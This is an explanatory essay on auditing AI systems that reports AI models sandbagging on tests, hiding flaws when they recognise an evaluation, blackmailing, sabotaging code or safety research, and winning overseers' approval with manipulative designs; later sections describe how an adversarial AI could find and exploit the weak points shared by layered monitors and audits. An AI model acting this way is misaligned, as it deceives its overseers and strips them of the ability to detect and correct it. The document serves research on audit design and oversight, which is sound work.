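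Repeating an audit is nearly useless if the auditor gives the same answer each time. Dong ran the Claude auditors at a setting that removes almost all randomness from their answers. One of them changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs.

Pooling 20 readings by models from three families raised the share of defects caught to 48.2%, but it also raised false alarms from 16% to 36%. Terra's pool had only 8 readings, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from mixing model families. Adding one sentence to Terra's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, raised the share of defects caught by 31 percentage points, with a similar increase in false alarms. Fixing a gap in the instructions that auditors share can therefore help more than adding auditors.

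*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a larger gain from mixing models. Five models searched for 24 known problems in the tests that developers use to evaluate AI agents. The best model found 13, and the five together found 20. Each model found at least one problem that the others missed. However, five runs of the best model might also have found more than 13.

Auditors looking for naturally occurring flaws in the same thing can find very different ones. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes 24 AI audits of software meant to prevent memory errors. Together they found 51 previously unpublished flaws. Fifteen of these appeared in only one audit, and only 14 appeared in at least half. Guidance made the audits more alike. Three audits by an open model without guidance had no finding in common, while three with full guidance shared 10 of the 25 flaws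 that any of them found.

AI assistance can also make human auditors more alike. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make an AI model fail, with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, people used an average of 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5 and produced more successful attacks. But the median number of people who tried each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5, and the number of failure types each person covered barely changed. This overlap in strategies could reduce how much a group gains from adding another member.

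Pooling can also help by averaging out noise. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that score how likely it is that someone has trained a model to behave harmfully. With the threshold set high enough to avoid all false alarms, single audits caught 5.6% of the harmful models, while an agent that combined several audits caught 49.4%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the figures were 40.4% and 55.8%. The gain was much smaller at this rate because single audits had already given many of the harmful models high scores. The stricter threshold excluded those models because a few harmless models had scored just as high.

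The clearest gains come from combining methods that work differently. Dong also planted faults in scientific reports and data. A program that checked whether each reported number matched its source caught all 49 reports with inconsistencies, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result for itself.

On 140 faulty data tables, a program of fixed checks caught 92 and the AI auditor correctly identified the fault in 61. Together they caught 110 and missed 30. They would have missed about 27 if their misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was only about 0.09. The AI auditor detected an atomic radius that was impossible given the other columns, which the fixed checks could not do, but it never detected duplicated rows.

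### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another searches for it without knowing what it is. In Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Adding any of the other teams' audits to the unsuccessful team's would therefore have uncovered the objective. But a test of one objective in one model cannot show whether the teams would have struggled with the same flaws.

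Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, single investigations found the root cause 10–13% of the time, and an agent that pooled many investigations found it 42% of the time. If four independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about as often as that agent did. If the agent pooled more than four, either the investigations tended to fail together or the agent discarded some correct answers.

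The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a secret cue. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. One team of auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

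In the first phase, the auditors accused every model except Cedar of sandbagging and classified only Oak correctly. Their measurements of Cedar's internal activity pointed to deception, but they didn't trust the method enough to rely on it. In the second phase, they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, and its performance jumped on several tests. Their estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

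But over the same period, their estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%, because they ran out of time to try the new method on the only test where Oak underperformed. They ended with two correct classifications out of five. A 1-out-of-n rule across the two phases would have flagged both sandbagging models, along with all three honest ones. The same people did both phases, so the game shows what a second method can add but doesn't test the effect of a second team.

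Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench allows a closer comparison of tools because the same AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With chat alone, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Two chat-only runs taken together would do as well only if they were fully independent. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

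For some flaws, changing the tool was more useful than adding runs. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, which ordinary chat revealed in 1 of 16 runs and a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words revealed in 14. None of the tools for inspecting internals helped to find a model's habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

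Sheshadri and colleagues report success rates for single runs, so the value of pairing runs has to be calculated. Transcripts of standard scenarios helped the agent find excessive deference but made concern for animal welfare harder to find. If runs are independent for a given behaviour, a pair of ordinary runs would find these two behaviours about 73% of the time on average, compared with 84.6% for two runs with transcripts and 85.5% for one of each. Mixing is much better than repeating the ordinary audit but barely better than repeating the audit with transcripts, even though these two behaviours illustrate the tools' different strengths well.

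The most direct data on second auditors come from an exercise that used research records rather than models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had 25 people audit the complete records of 22 experiments, 12 with planted flaws and 10 without. Three to six people audited each record, and each audit lasted up to 90 minutes. The auditors could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

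The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. The researchers gave full credit for identifying a flaw precisely and half credit for a partial diagnosis. For pairs of audits, they counted the better result on each flaw. They scored AI auditors the same way, pairing two audits in which the same model followed different procedures. The last column of the table is calculated from the first.

| Auditor | One audit | Two audits | Two audits, if independent |
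|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.9% | 33.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.8% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.1% | 45.5% | 60.4% |

Adding a second human auditor helped more than running any of the three models a second time, although the models were better auditors individually. If the scores are treated as success rates, the correlation between misses is about 0.3 for two people and about 0.55 to 0.65 for two runs of one model. All the human auditors received the same two AI-written audits at the start, which may have led them to miss some of the same things, so the correlation between two people might have been even lower without those audits.

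Pooling all the human audits of each record raised the score to 47.0%, compared with the roughly two-thirds expected if the audits were independent. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor. In one record, four of five people fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none of them found either of the other two serious flaws. People and models missed somewhat different flaws. Sol fully identified two that no person had even partly identified, and people fully identified one that every AI auditor had missed. Pooling all the human and AI reports still left 13 flaws without a full diagnosis.

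Reaching these pooled scores in practice would require someone to pick out the correct diagnoses from up to five guesses per person for each record. The auditors also struggled to tell sabotaged records from honest ones. At one threshold, they caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If four auditors raised false alarms independently at that rate, 77% of honest records would be flagged by at least one of them.

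### Why a planted flaw may be easier to find

Auditors in these games know that a flaw may be present, and often what kind of flaw to look for. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that each record had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. An auditor of a real system doesn't have that reason to keep searching after an hour of finding nothing.

Planting a flaw can also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their agent's success also varied greatly with how the flaw was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on models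 that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the rate for natural flaws.

Researchers can plant only flaws that they have thought of, and they usually check that the flaw shows up under some test. Their experiments therefore leave out the flaws that every auditor would miss because nobody imagined them. The saboteur models in Anthropic's blind audit were even easier to catch, because the company had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

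Natural flaws can also be harder to recognise than planted ones, which the experimenters have already defined as flaws. Models from three families read Dong's 110 defective programs and missed 57 of them. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the written specification did not make clear what the program should have done. An auditor may notice such behaviour and reasonably decide that nothing is wrong.

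However, some planted flaws are harder to find than natural ones. The team that built Cedar trained it to imitate a weaker model closely, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to detect, for example because the model might reason about it openly. They also warn that training on a few examples may restore hidden abilities more easily in models with a secret cue than in models that underperform for reasons of their own. Planted flaws are therefore better for comparing auditors than for estimating how many real flaws they would miss, and even the comparison may favour tools that detect traces of the planting.

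### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The overlap between two auditors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a system has in total. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection and applies it to AI-assisted work.

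Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second auditor found half of the flaws that the first had found. If that auditor finds half of all flaws, the 15 findings imply a total of 30. The two auditors found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain. In general, if the auditors find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m of these are the same,

estimated total = n₁n₂/m

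The formula fails when the auditors have no findings in common, because it then divides by zero. A common correction, named after Chapman, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives about 29.5. *Context Engineering* applies the correction to a case in which one review found nothing and another found 12 problems. The resulting estimate is 12, which implies that no problems remain. But a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about what the other reviewer missed, so the estimate is not evidence that the other reviewer found everything.

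The method assumes that the auditors' findings are independent. If the findings are positively correlated, for example because the auditors find the same easy flaws, the overlap is larger and the estimate of unfound flaws is too low. Suppose the system in the example has another 20 flaws that neither auditor could ever find. The counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, giving an estimate of 5 unfound flaws, but the true number would be 25.

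The size of the error follows from the covariance between the auditors' findings, which equals the covariance between their misses. Let N be the true number of flaws and f₁ and f₂ the shares that the two auditors find. On average, the overlap is N(f₁f₂ + Cov), so the estimate is roughly

N × f₁f₂/(f₁f₂ + Cov)

With the invisible flaws included, N is 50, f₁ is 0.4, f₂ is 0.3 and the covariance is 0.08, so the estimate is 50 × 0.12/0.20 = 30. The correlation is only about 0.36, which is plausible for two auditors of the same kind. The estimate is too high if the covariance is negative, which can happen when one method is good at finding what the other misses.

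Experiments with planted faults can check the method's estimate against the true number. In Dong's data tables, the fixed checks found 92 faults and the AI auditor found 61, including 43 that both found. The formula gives a total of about 131 faults, with 21 unfound. The true total was 140, with 30 unfound, so the estimate was too low even though the fixed checks and the AI auditor worked very differently and their results were almost uncorrelated.

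The error is much larger for Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors. Two auditors with average results would each find about 7.2 of the 33 flaws, counting partial diagnoses as half. Together they would find about 11.2, with about 3.3 found by both. The estimated total would be 16 flaws, with fewer than 5 unfound, when almost 22 would actually remain.

The three counts from two auditors cannot reveal this error, because a small set of flaws examined by independent auditors can produce the same counts as a large set examined by correlated ones. Adding auditors gives some warning, since further audits will probably find more flaws if many have turned up in only one audit, as 15 of the 51 did in the Rust study. But no count includes the flaws that every auditor would miss, so when the auditors use similar methods, it is safer to treat an estimate based on overlap as a minimum.

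## Audited systems that adapt to their auditors

An AI model can adapt to inspection, unlike a backup generator. Developers train models on human judgements and on text that describes common safety tests, and they change models that fail audits. These practices can raise the miss rates of several audits at once, even when the auditors are competent and work separately.

### The argument from human models

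Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described one form of this problem in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine that developers have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason about most subjects as well as people can, and want it to design a new city's mass transit. The developers are fairly confident that the system is safe, but not certain, so they first run it in a sandbox on invented data, initially for an ordinary city and then for stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to use the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

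Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the decision should depend partly on whether the system contains a human model, such as a component that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. They assume that what people approve of with limited time and information can differ from what they would want on reflection. For example, people may approve a transit plan because its flaws are hard to see.

A commenter on the post objected that this distinction is usually less clear than the transit example suggests. Travel time and reliability measure a transit system's quality without relying on anyone's opinion, but nobody has a similar measure for human values in general. That weakens the case for avoiding human models, since developers may have no other target. It also means that auditors in most other fields have little to rely on besides human judgement.

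The argument also assumes that people audit the sandbox designs by judging whether they are good, with no separate measure of what they would want on reflection. John Maxwell, who gave the example of three safety measures that each work 60% of the time, proposed a way to test the system without such a measure. Developers would treat ordinary approval as the true goal and give the system a deliberately distorted version of it. They would then check whether any of the system's outputs were very bad by the undistorted standard. A system that did well under several distortions might also cope with the real gap between approval and what people want.

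Maxwell's test depends on choosing distortions that resemble the real gap, and he asked for plausible ways that gap could cause a catastrophe. Another participant suggested an output designed to win the programmers' approval while giving the system control over more resources. Adding random errors to the approval data would not reproduce this failure, because the danger comes from a search for outputs that fool people.

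The central premise is that a system with a human model shares information with its auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If the system can predict what people will approve of, its outputs carry more information about the auditors' judgement, and a bad design is more likely to have the features that auditors like. An accurate human model might also include people's wish not to be fooled, which would count against deceptive designs. But developers would then rely on the system having learned that wish correctly, and the audit would no longer be an independent check on whether it had.

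Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was also at DeepMind by 2021, replied that a useful audit requires the system to know something about people. The audit checks whether outputs fit human preferences, which a system can hardly satisfy without information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant partly concede this. A transit system exists to serve people, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever wrote them. Independence from the auditors is therefore a matter of degree. Another participant warned that minimising human modelling might make whatever modelling remains harder to inspect.

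Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that approval is weaker evidence of quality when the system models approval. Suppose 70% of a system's designs are good, and auditors approve 95% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is

(0.7 × 0.95)/(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

If a human model helps bad designs to look good, so that auditors approve 80% of them, this probability falls to about 73%.

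Adding more human auditors would help much less once the system has adapted to them. If three auditors judge independently and each approves 20% of bad designs, all three approve a given bad design 0.8% of the time. If each approves 80%, all three approve it 51% of the time. Replacing one of these auditors with a simulation of travel times that still passes only 20% of bad designs would lower that rate to about 13%.

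Shah accepted that making audits less independent increases risk, but he thought that getting the alignment method right affects risk far more. In the same example, if the human model also raises the share of good designs from 70% to 95%, an approved design is good about 96% of the time, which is better than without the human model. The share must reach about 90% to break even. Shah's reply therefore holds if human models make systems much more likely to do what people want, but not if they mostly make outputs more convincing.

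### Where Garrabrant and Shah still differ

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), he argued that overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people for legitimate purposes or to manipulate them. A rule against all human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation.

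Shah initially held that how much a system models people depends on its task, and that the source of its feedback matters little. He partly changed his mind during the conversation. Overseers who judge only a system's results need not reveal much about themselves, but overseers who also judge its reasoning teach it a good deal about how people think. For a physics system, Shah guessed that judging the reasoning might increase the information it gets about people tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales system, which has to model people anyway, he guessed an increase of about 1%.

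This concession points to a trade-off in auditing. Feedback on reasoning can correct a system that reaches good results in a dangerous way, but it also gives the system more information about what its overseers look for.

Shah remained more optimistic, expecting oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation by systems that model people. He thought a plan without human models was unlikely to work. A system far more capable than people could also start studying them on its own to gain more resources. Garrabrant agreed that a plan without human models would probably fail, but he didn't think any other plan was likely to work either. He wanted researchers to pursue both approaches because they carry different kinds of risk. Their disagreement depends largely on how well overseers can detect manipulation, and neither man had measurements of that.

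### Repeated auditing and repair

Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system with a human model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. An exam score is a fairly good measure of knowledge when the student has studied the material. Studying past papers also raises the score, but as the score rises this way, it reflects the student's knowledge less closely.

Audits can have a similar effect on a system that has no human model. If auditors reject a design, the developers adjust the system and try again, which selects for versions whose flaws the auditors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. In-loop optimisation happens inside the system, when it searches for outputs that people will approve of. They consider outer-loop optimisation less dangerous because its pressure is weaker and less frequent.

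Outer-loop optimisation can still undo much of an audit's value. Suppose an audit examines 100 systems that each contain a dangerous flaw, and finds 90 of the flaws. The developers repair those 90 systems, but 20% of the repairs only hide the flaw from the audit instead of removing it. All 100 systems then pass, and 28 of them are still dangerous: the 10 that the audit missed and 18 with hidden flaws. If the developers had scrapped the 90 systems instead, only 10 dangerous ones would have passed.

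Repeating the same audit would not find the 18 hidden flaws, but a different audit that played no part in the repairs might. If it finds 90% of the remaining flaws and the developers scrap the systems that fail, about 3 dangerous systems are left. If they instead repair the failed systems with the same mixed success, about 8 are left. An audit loses some of its value as a separate check each time developers use its findings to guide repairs, although ignoring the findings would be worse.

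This happened in real models when Kutasov and colleagues trained them on dilemmas like those in their test. Results improved on that test but not in separate audits. Tripling the amount of training data cut harmful behaviour on the test from about 3% to about 1%. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The models' initial training predated the test's publication, so it could not have included descriptions of the test.

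Anthropic used this kind of training in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different safety training. The original test alone would not have revealed this difference.

Changing a test's scenarios can reveal problems that the old ones no longer show. A year after the first blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These are case studies, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

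Repairs do not have to be superficial. Kutasov and colleagues' alternative, training on advice about users' own dilemmas, used about one twenty-eighth as much data, and its improvement carried over to a broader assessment. They could distinguish it from a superficial repair only because they had other tests that the training did not target.

### How well models recognise tests

A model may behave differently during a test because it recognises the test, even if developers never trained it on that test. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness by asking models directly, searching their written reasoning for remarks about tests, or examining their internal activity.

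In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Anthropic's rise partly reflects model size, because its lowest score came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

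The details of the method affect these scores. All the models tended to see conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, so the choice of real transcripts can change the rankings. Questions that work well on one model can also understate another's ability. A direct question may make a model more suspicious, and the model may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly.

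Models mention tests unprompted at very different rates. Li and colleagues cite 2025 findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs, and that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

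A model that rarely remarks on being tested may still recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which they raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who searched only for spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining. Anthropic likewise describes awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

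Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report similar results for smaller models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They could distinguish tests from real conversations by the internal activity of all six open models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the signal was present before any fine-tuning, so developers are unlikely to remove it just by changing safety training.

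One experiment suggests that unspoken awareness may be less common in models that reason at length. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* used models trained to add an unnecessary feature to their code whenever they believed they were in a test. The models nearly always mentioned the test when they added the feature, unless they were instructed to answer without reasoning. These models had not been trained to keep quiet about tests, so the result may not hold for models whose training discourages such remarks.

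### What recognition does to behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tested this in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to test awareness, such as one for fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal state directly. However, the feature may have affected more than the model's belief that it was being tested.

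Observational studies point the same way but are harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. The models' reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of tasks that called for a single response and 6% of tasks in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This difference might have arisen because the more obviously dangerous tasks made the model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then went ahead with the task anyway.

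Results for Chinese models also vary. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a version of Anthropic's misalignment test in which Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the UK AI Security Institute found that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, was about as likely to use blackmail whether or not it said it was in a test. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding remarks about tests to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

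Awareness of being tested can also change a model's behaviour in different directions. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought someone was testing its abilities than when it thought someone was testing its limits. An auditor might therefore overestimate harmful compliance in a test that resembles an exam and underestimate it in one that resembles a safety check.

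### Evaluation awareness as a common cause

Every behavioural audit depends on the model behaving during the audit as it would in real use. A model that hides a flaw whenever it recognises a test can pass all of these audits, however different their prompts are. Evaluation awareness is then a common cause of missed flaws, and it limits how far adding behavioural audits can reduce risk, just as flaws that every audit misses do.

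Suppose a behavioural audit finds a flaw 70% of the time if the model does not recognise the test, and never if it does. There is a 50% chance of recognition, so one audit misses 65% of flaws. If a model recognises either all such audits or none, three audits all miss a flaw with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³ ≈ 51%

If recognition depends separately on the cues in each audit, the figure is 0.65³, or about 27%. The value of adding behavioural audits therefore depends on whether the same models recognise all of them.

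Models seem to recognize some tests much more readily than others. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answers when it believed it was in a test, while suppressing any mention of tests in its reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% on a standard set of harmful requests. When its instructions included a statement that it was in a test, the rate on the harmful requests rose to 94.3%. When they included a statement that it was not, it almost never added the sign on either set. This model responded mainly to the format of exam questions, so it would have recognized some audits in a varied set more readily than others. More capable models may detect subtler cues. In Li and colleagues' study, three leading models scored how likely a transcript was to come from a test, and on some benchmarks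 their average score was above 0.83 out of 1.

More realistic tests could be harder for AI systems to recognize as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built a tool that simulates the environments in which people use AI agents. But visual or technical detail alone may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends on whether the task is plausible, not on how realistic the scenario is. If every auditor uses the same simulator, any clue it leaves will appear in all their audits.

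Inspecting a model's internals may reveal a flaw even when the model behaves well, because signs of the flaw may remain in its internal activity. Suppose the third audit in the example is an inspection that also misses 65% of flaws but is unaffected by recognition. If recognition is common to the two behavioural audits, all three audits miss a flaw about 35% of the time instead of 51%. The gain comes entirely from removing the common cause from the third audit, since the inspection alone is no better than the audit it replaces.

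Inspection is not completely separate from behaviour, however, because inspectors still have to run the model on prompts. If the model recognises a test early on, the activity that leads to the harmful behaviour may never occur. Inspectors might instead look for the recognition itself and discount any test in which they find it. Donnelly and colleagues tried this on their model with three kinds of tool. At the best point for reading the model's activity, the tools' median scores were between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5. On one set of prompts, all three did little better than guessing. The tools had to predict the section sign without knowing what it meant, which made the task harder, but the model's reliance on obvious cues made it easier.

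Directly suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could make behavioural audits more informative even if nobody can detect that recognition reliably. Heidari and colleagues changed how often models mentioned tests by adjusting the corresponding internal signal, but large adjustments could make a model produce empty or broken answers. Auditors would have to determine whether a model misbehaved because it no longer recognised the test or because the adjustment had damaged it.

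A model that recognises a test cannot thereby change training data that already exists, so reviewing that data may avoid this common cause of failure altogether. But the review can also be gamed, because material that someone has optimised against a safety screen can pass it. If the model under audit helped to write or select the data, behavioural audits and the data review could again fail for the same reason.

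A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make an audit inconclusive. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned tests so often. That refusal is more useful than a clean report because the developer learns that the audit has not lowered the risk. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in its 2026 tests, but it lists growing evaluation awareness as a limitation of those tests. When it placed models in the middle of ongoing sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases.

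### Intelligent adversaries

An online critic of Dung and Mai's table of shared failure modes objected that such studies are irrelevant when there is an intelligent adversary. An adversary can deliberately cause failures that would rarely coincide by chance to happen together. The critic accepted that studying correlation might help with current systems, but not with more powerful ones that search for ways past every layer.

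The objection is right about average correlations. If a flaw arises by chance and two auditors work separately, the probability that both miss it is the average of θ_Aθ_B, where θ_A and θ_B are the flaw's difficulties for the two audits, meaning the probability that each audit misses it. An adversary who knows the audits can instead choose the flaw with the highest θ_Aθ_B, so the relevant probability of joint failure is that maximum.

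The maximum also depends on which audits a developer combines. The earlier audit misses 2% of flaws involving rare languages and 58% of those involving tampered training data. Suppose again that the two kinds are equally common. The developer can pair this audit with another that has the same weakness or one that has the opposite weakness.

| Second audit | Joint failure, flaw arises by chance | Joint failure, adversary chooses the flaw |
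|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 16.8% | 33.6% |
| Opposite weakness | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The adversary doubles the risk for the first pair but gains nothing against the second, where at least one audit is strong against each kind of flaw. Knowing where each audit is weak is therefore more useful against an adversary than knowing the average correlation. The table makes the second pair look safer than it would be in practice, since a real adversary could look for a third kind of flaw that both audits miss.

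An adversary who doesn't know the weak points has to search for them, and correlation between the layers affects how long that takes. If three layers each miss 10% of attempts independently, an adversary needs an average of 1,000 random attempts to get past all three. If the layers always fail together, the average is 10. This difference matters little to someone who can try thousands of attacks on a private copy of the defences, but it matters a great deal if the first failed attempt triggers a shutdown, because the chance of success is then 0.1% with independent layers and 10% with perfectly correlated ones.

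In an essay defending the use of many imperfect safety methods, the AI researcher Beren Millidge grants that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AGI might defeat them all at once, in which case the correlation between their failures would approach 1. But he argues that the AGI would not know exactly which defences it faced and, if its developers were careful, could not realistically find out without setting off an alarm. He adds that some methods limit the AGI's computing power or memory, which makes it less able to search for weaknesses in the others.

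Millidge's reply holds when the defences are secret and someone sees failed attempts and acts on them. Secrecy is hard to maintain because researchers publish their tests and models learn from published text. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models score as safer when their training has taught them how evaluations work, even if they never mention a test. Kutasov and colleagues could rule out such knowledge only by using models older than the test.

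If developers repeatedly adjust a model until it passes an audit, the model adapts to the audit's blind spots, even if nobody has described the audit to it. Keeping an audit's design secret therefore offers little protection if its results feed back into training. Secrecy also doesn't help against a dishonest developer, who usually knows which audits to expect and may have helped arrange them.

Secrecy also does not protect against a flaw that every layer misses, because a system can exploit that flaw without knowing the layers exist. Hiding the layers makes their weak points harder to find but does not reduce the number they share.

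## Field studies of human auditors

Human auditors may also report differently depending on who hires them, and work less carefully if they know someone else will check the same thing. Economists and psychologists have tested both effects, mostly in settings where they could find out what a careful and honest auditor would have reported.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples. The rules included safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost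 about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with the state regulator. Of the 473 plants, about half kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
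- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 44.3% of back-check readings were over the limit, compared with 15.5% of the auditors' readings. The auditors therefore missed at least 65% of violations, and more if any of their reported violations were false alarms. At plants with the new system, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 14%.

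Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the plants with the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

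Six months after the last audits, plants with the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants could expect severe penalties.

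According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the trial. India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having ties to the companies they audit, but leave auditors' pay to future guidelines. Auditors' reports may go unused, because almost half of the posts at the state pollution boards are vacant.

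### Why separate auditors can err in the same direction

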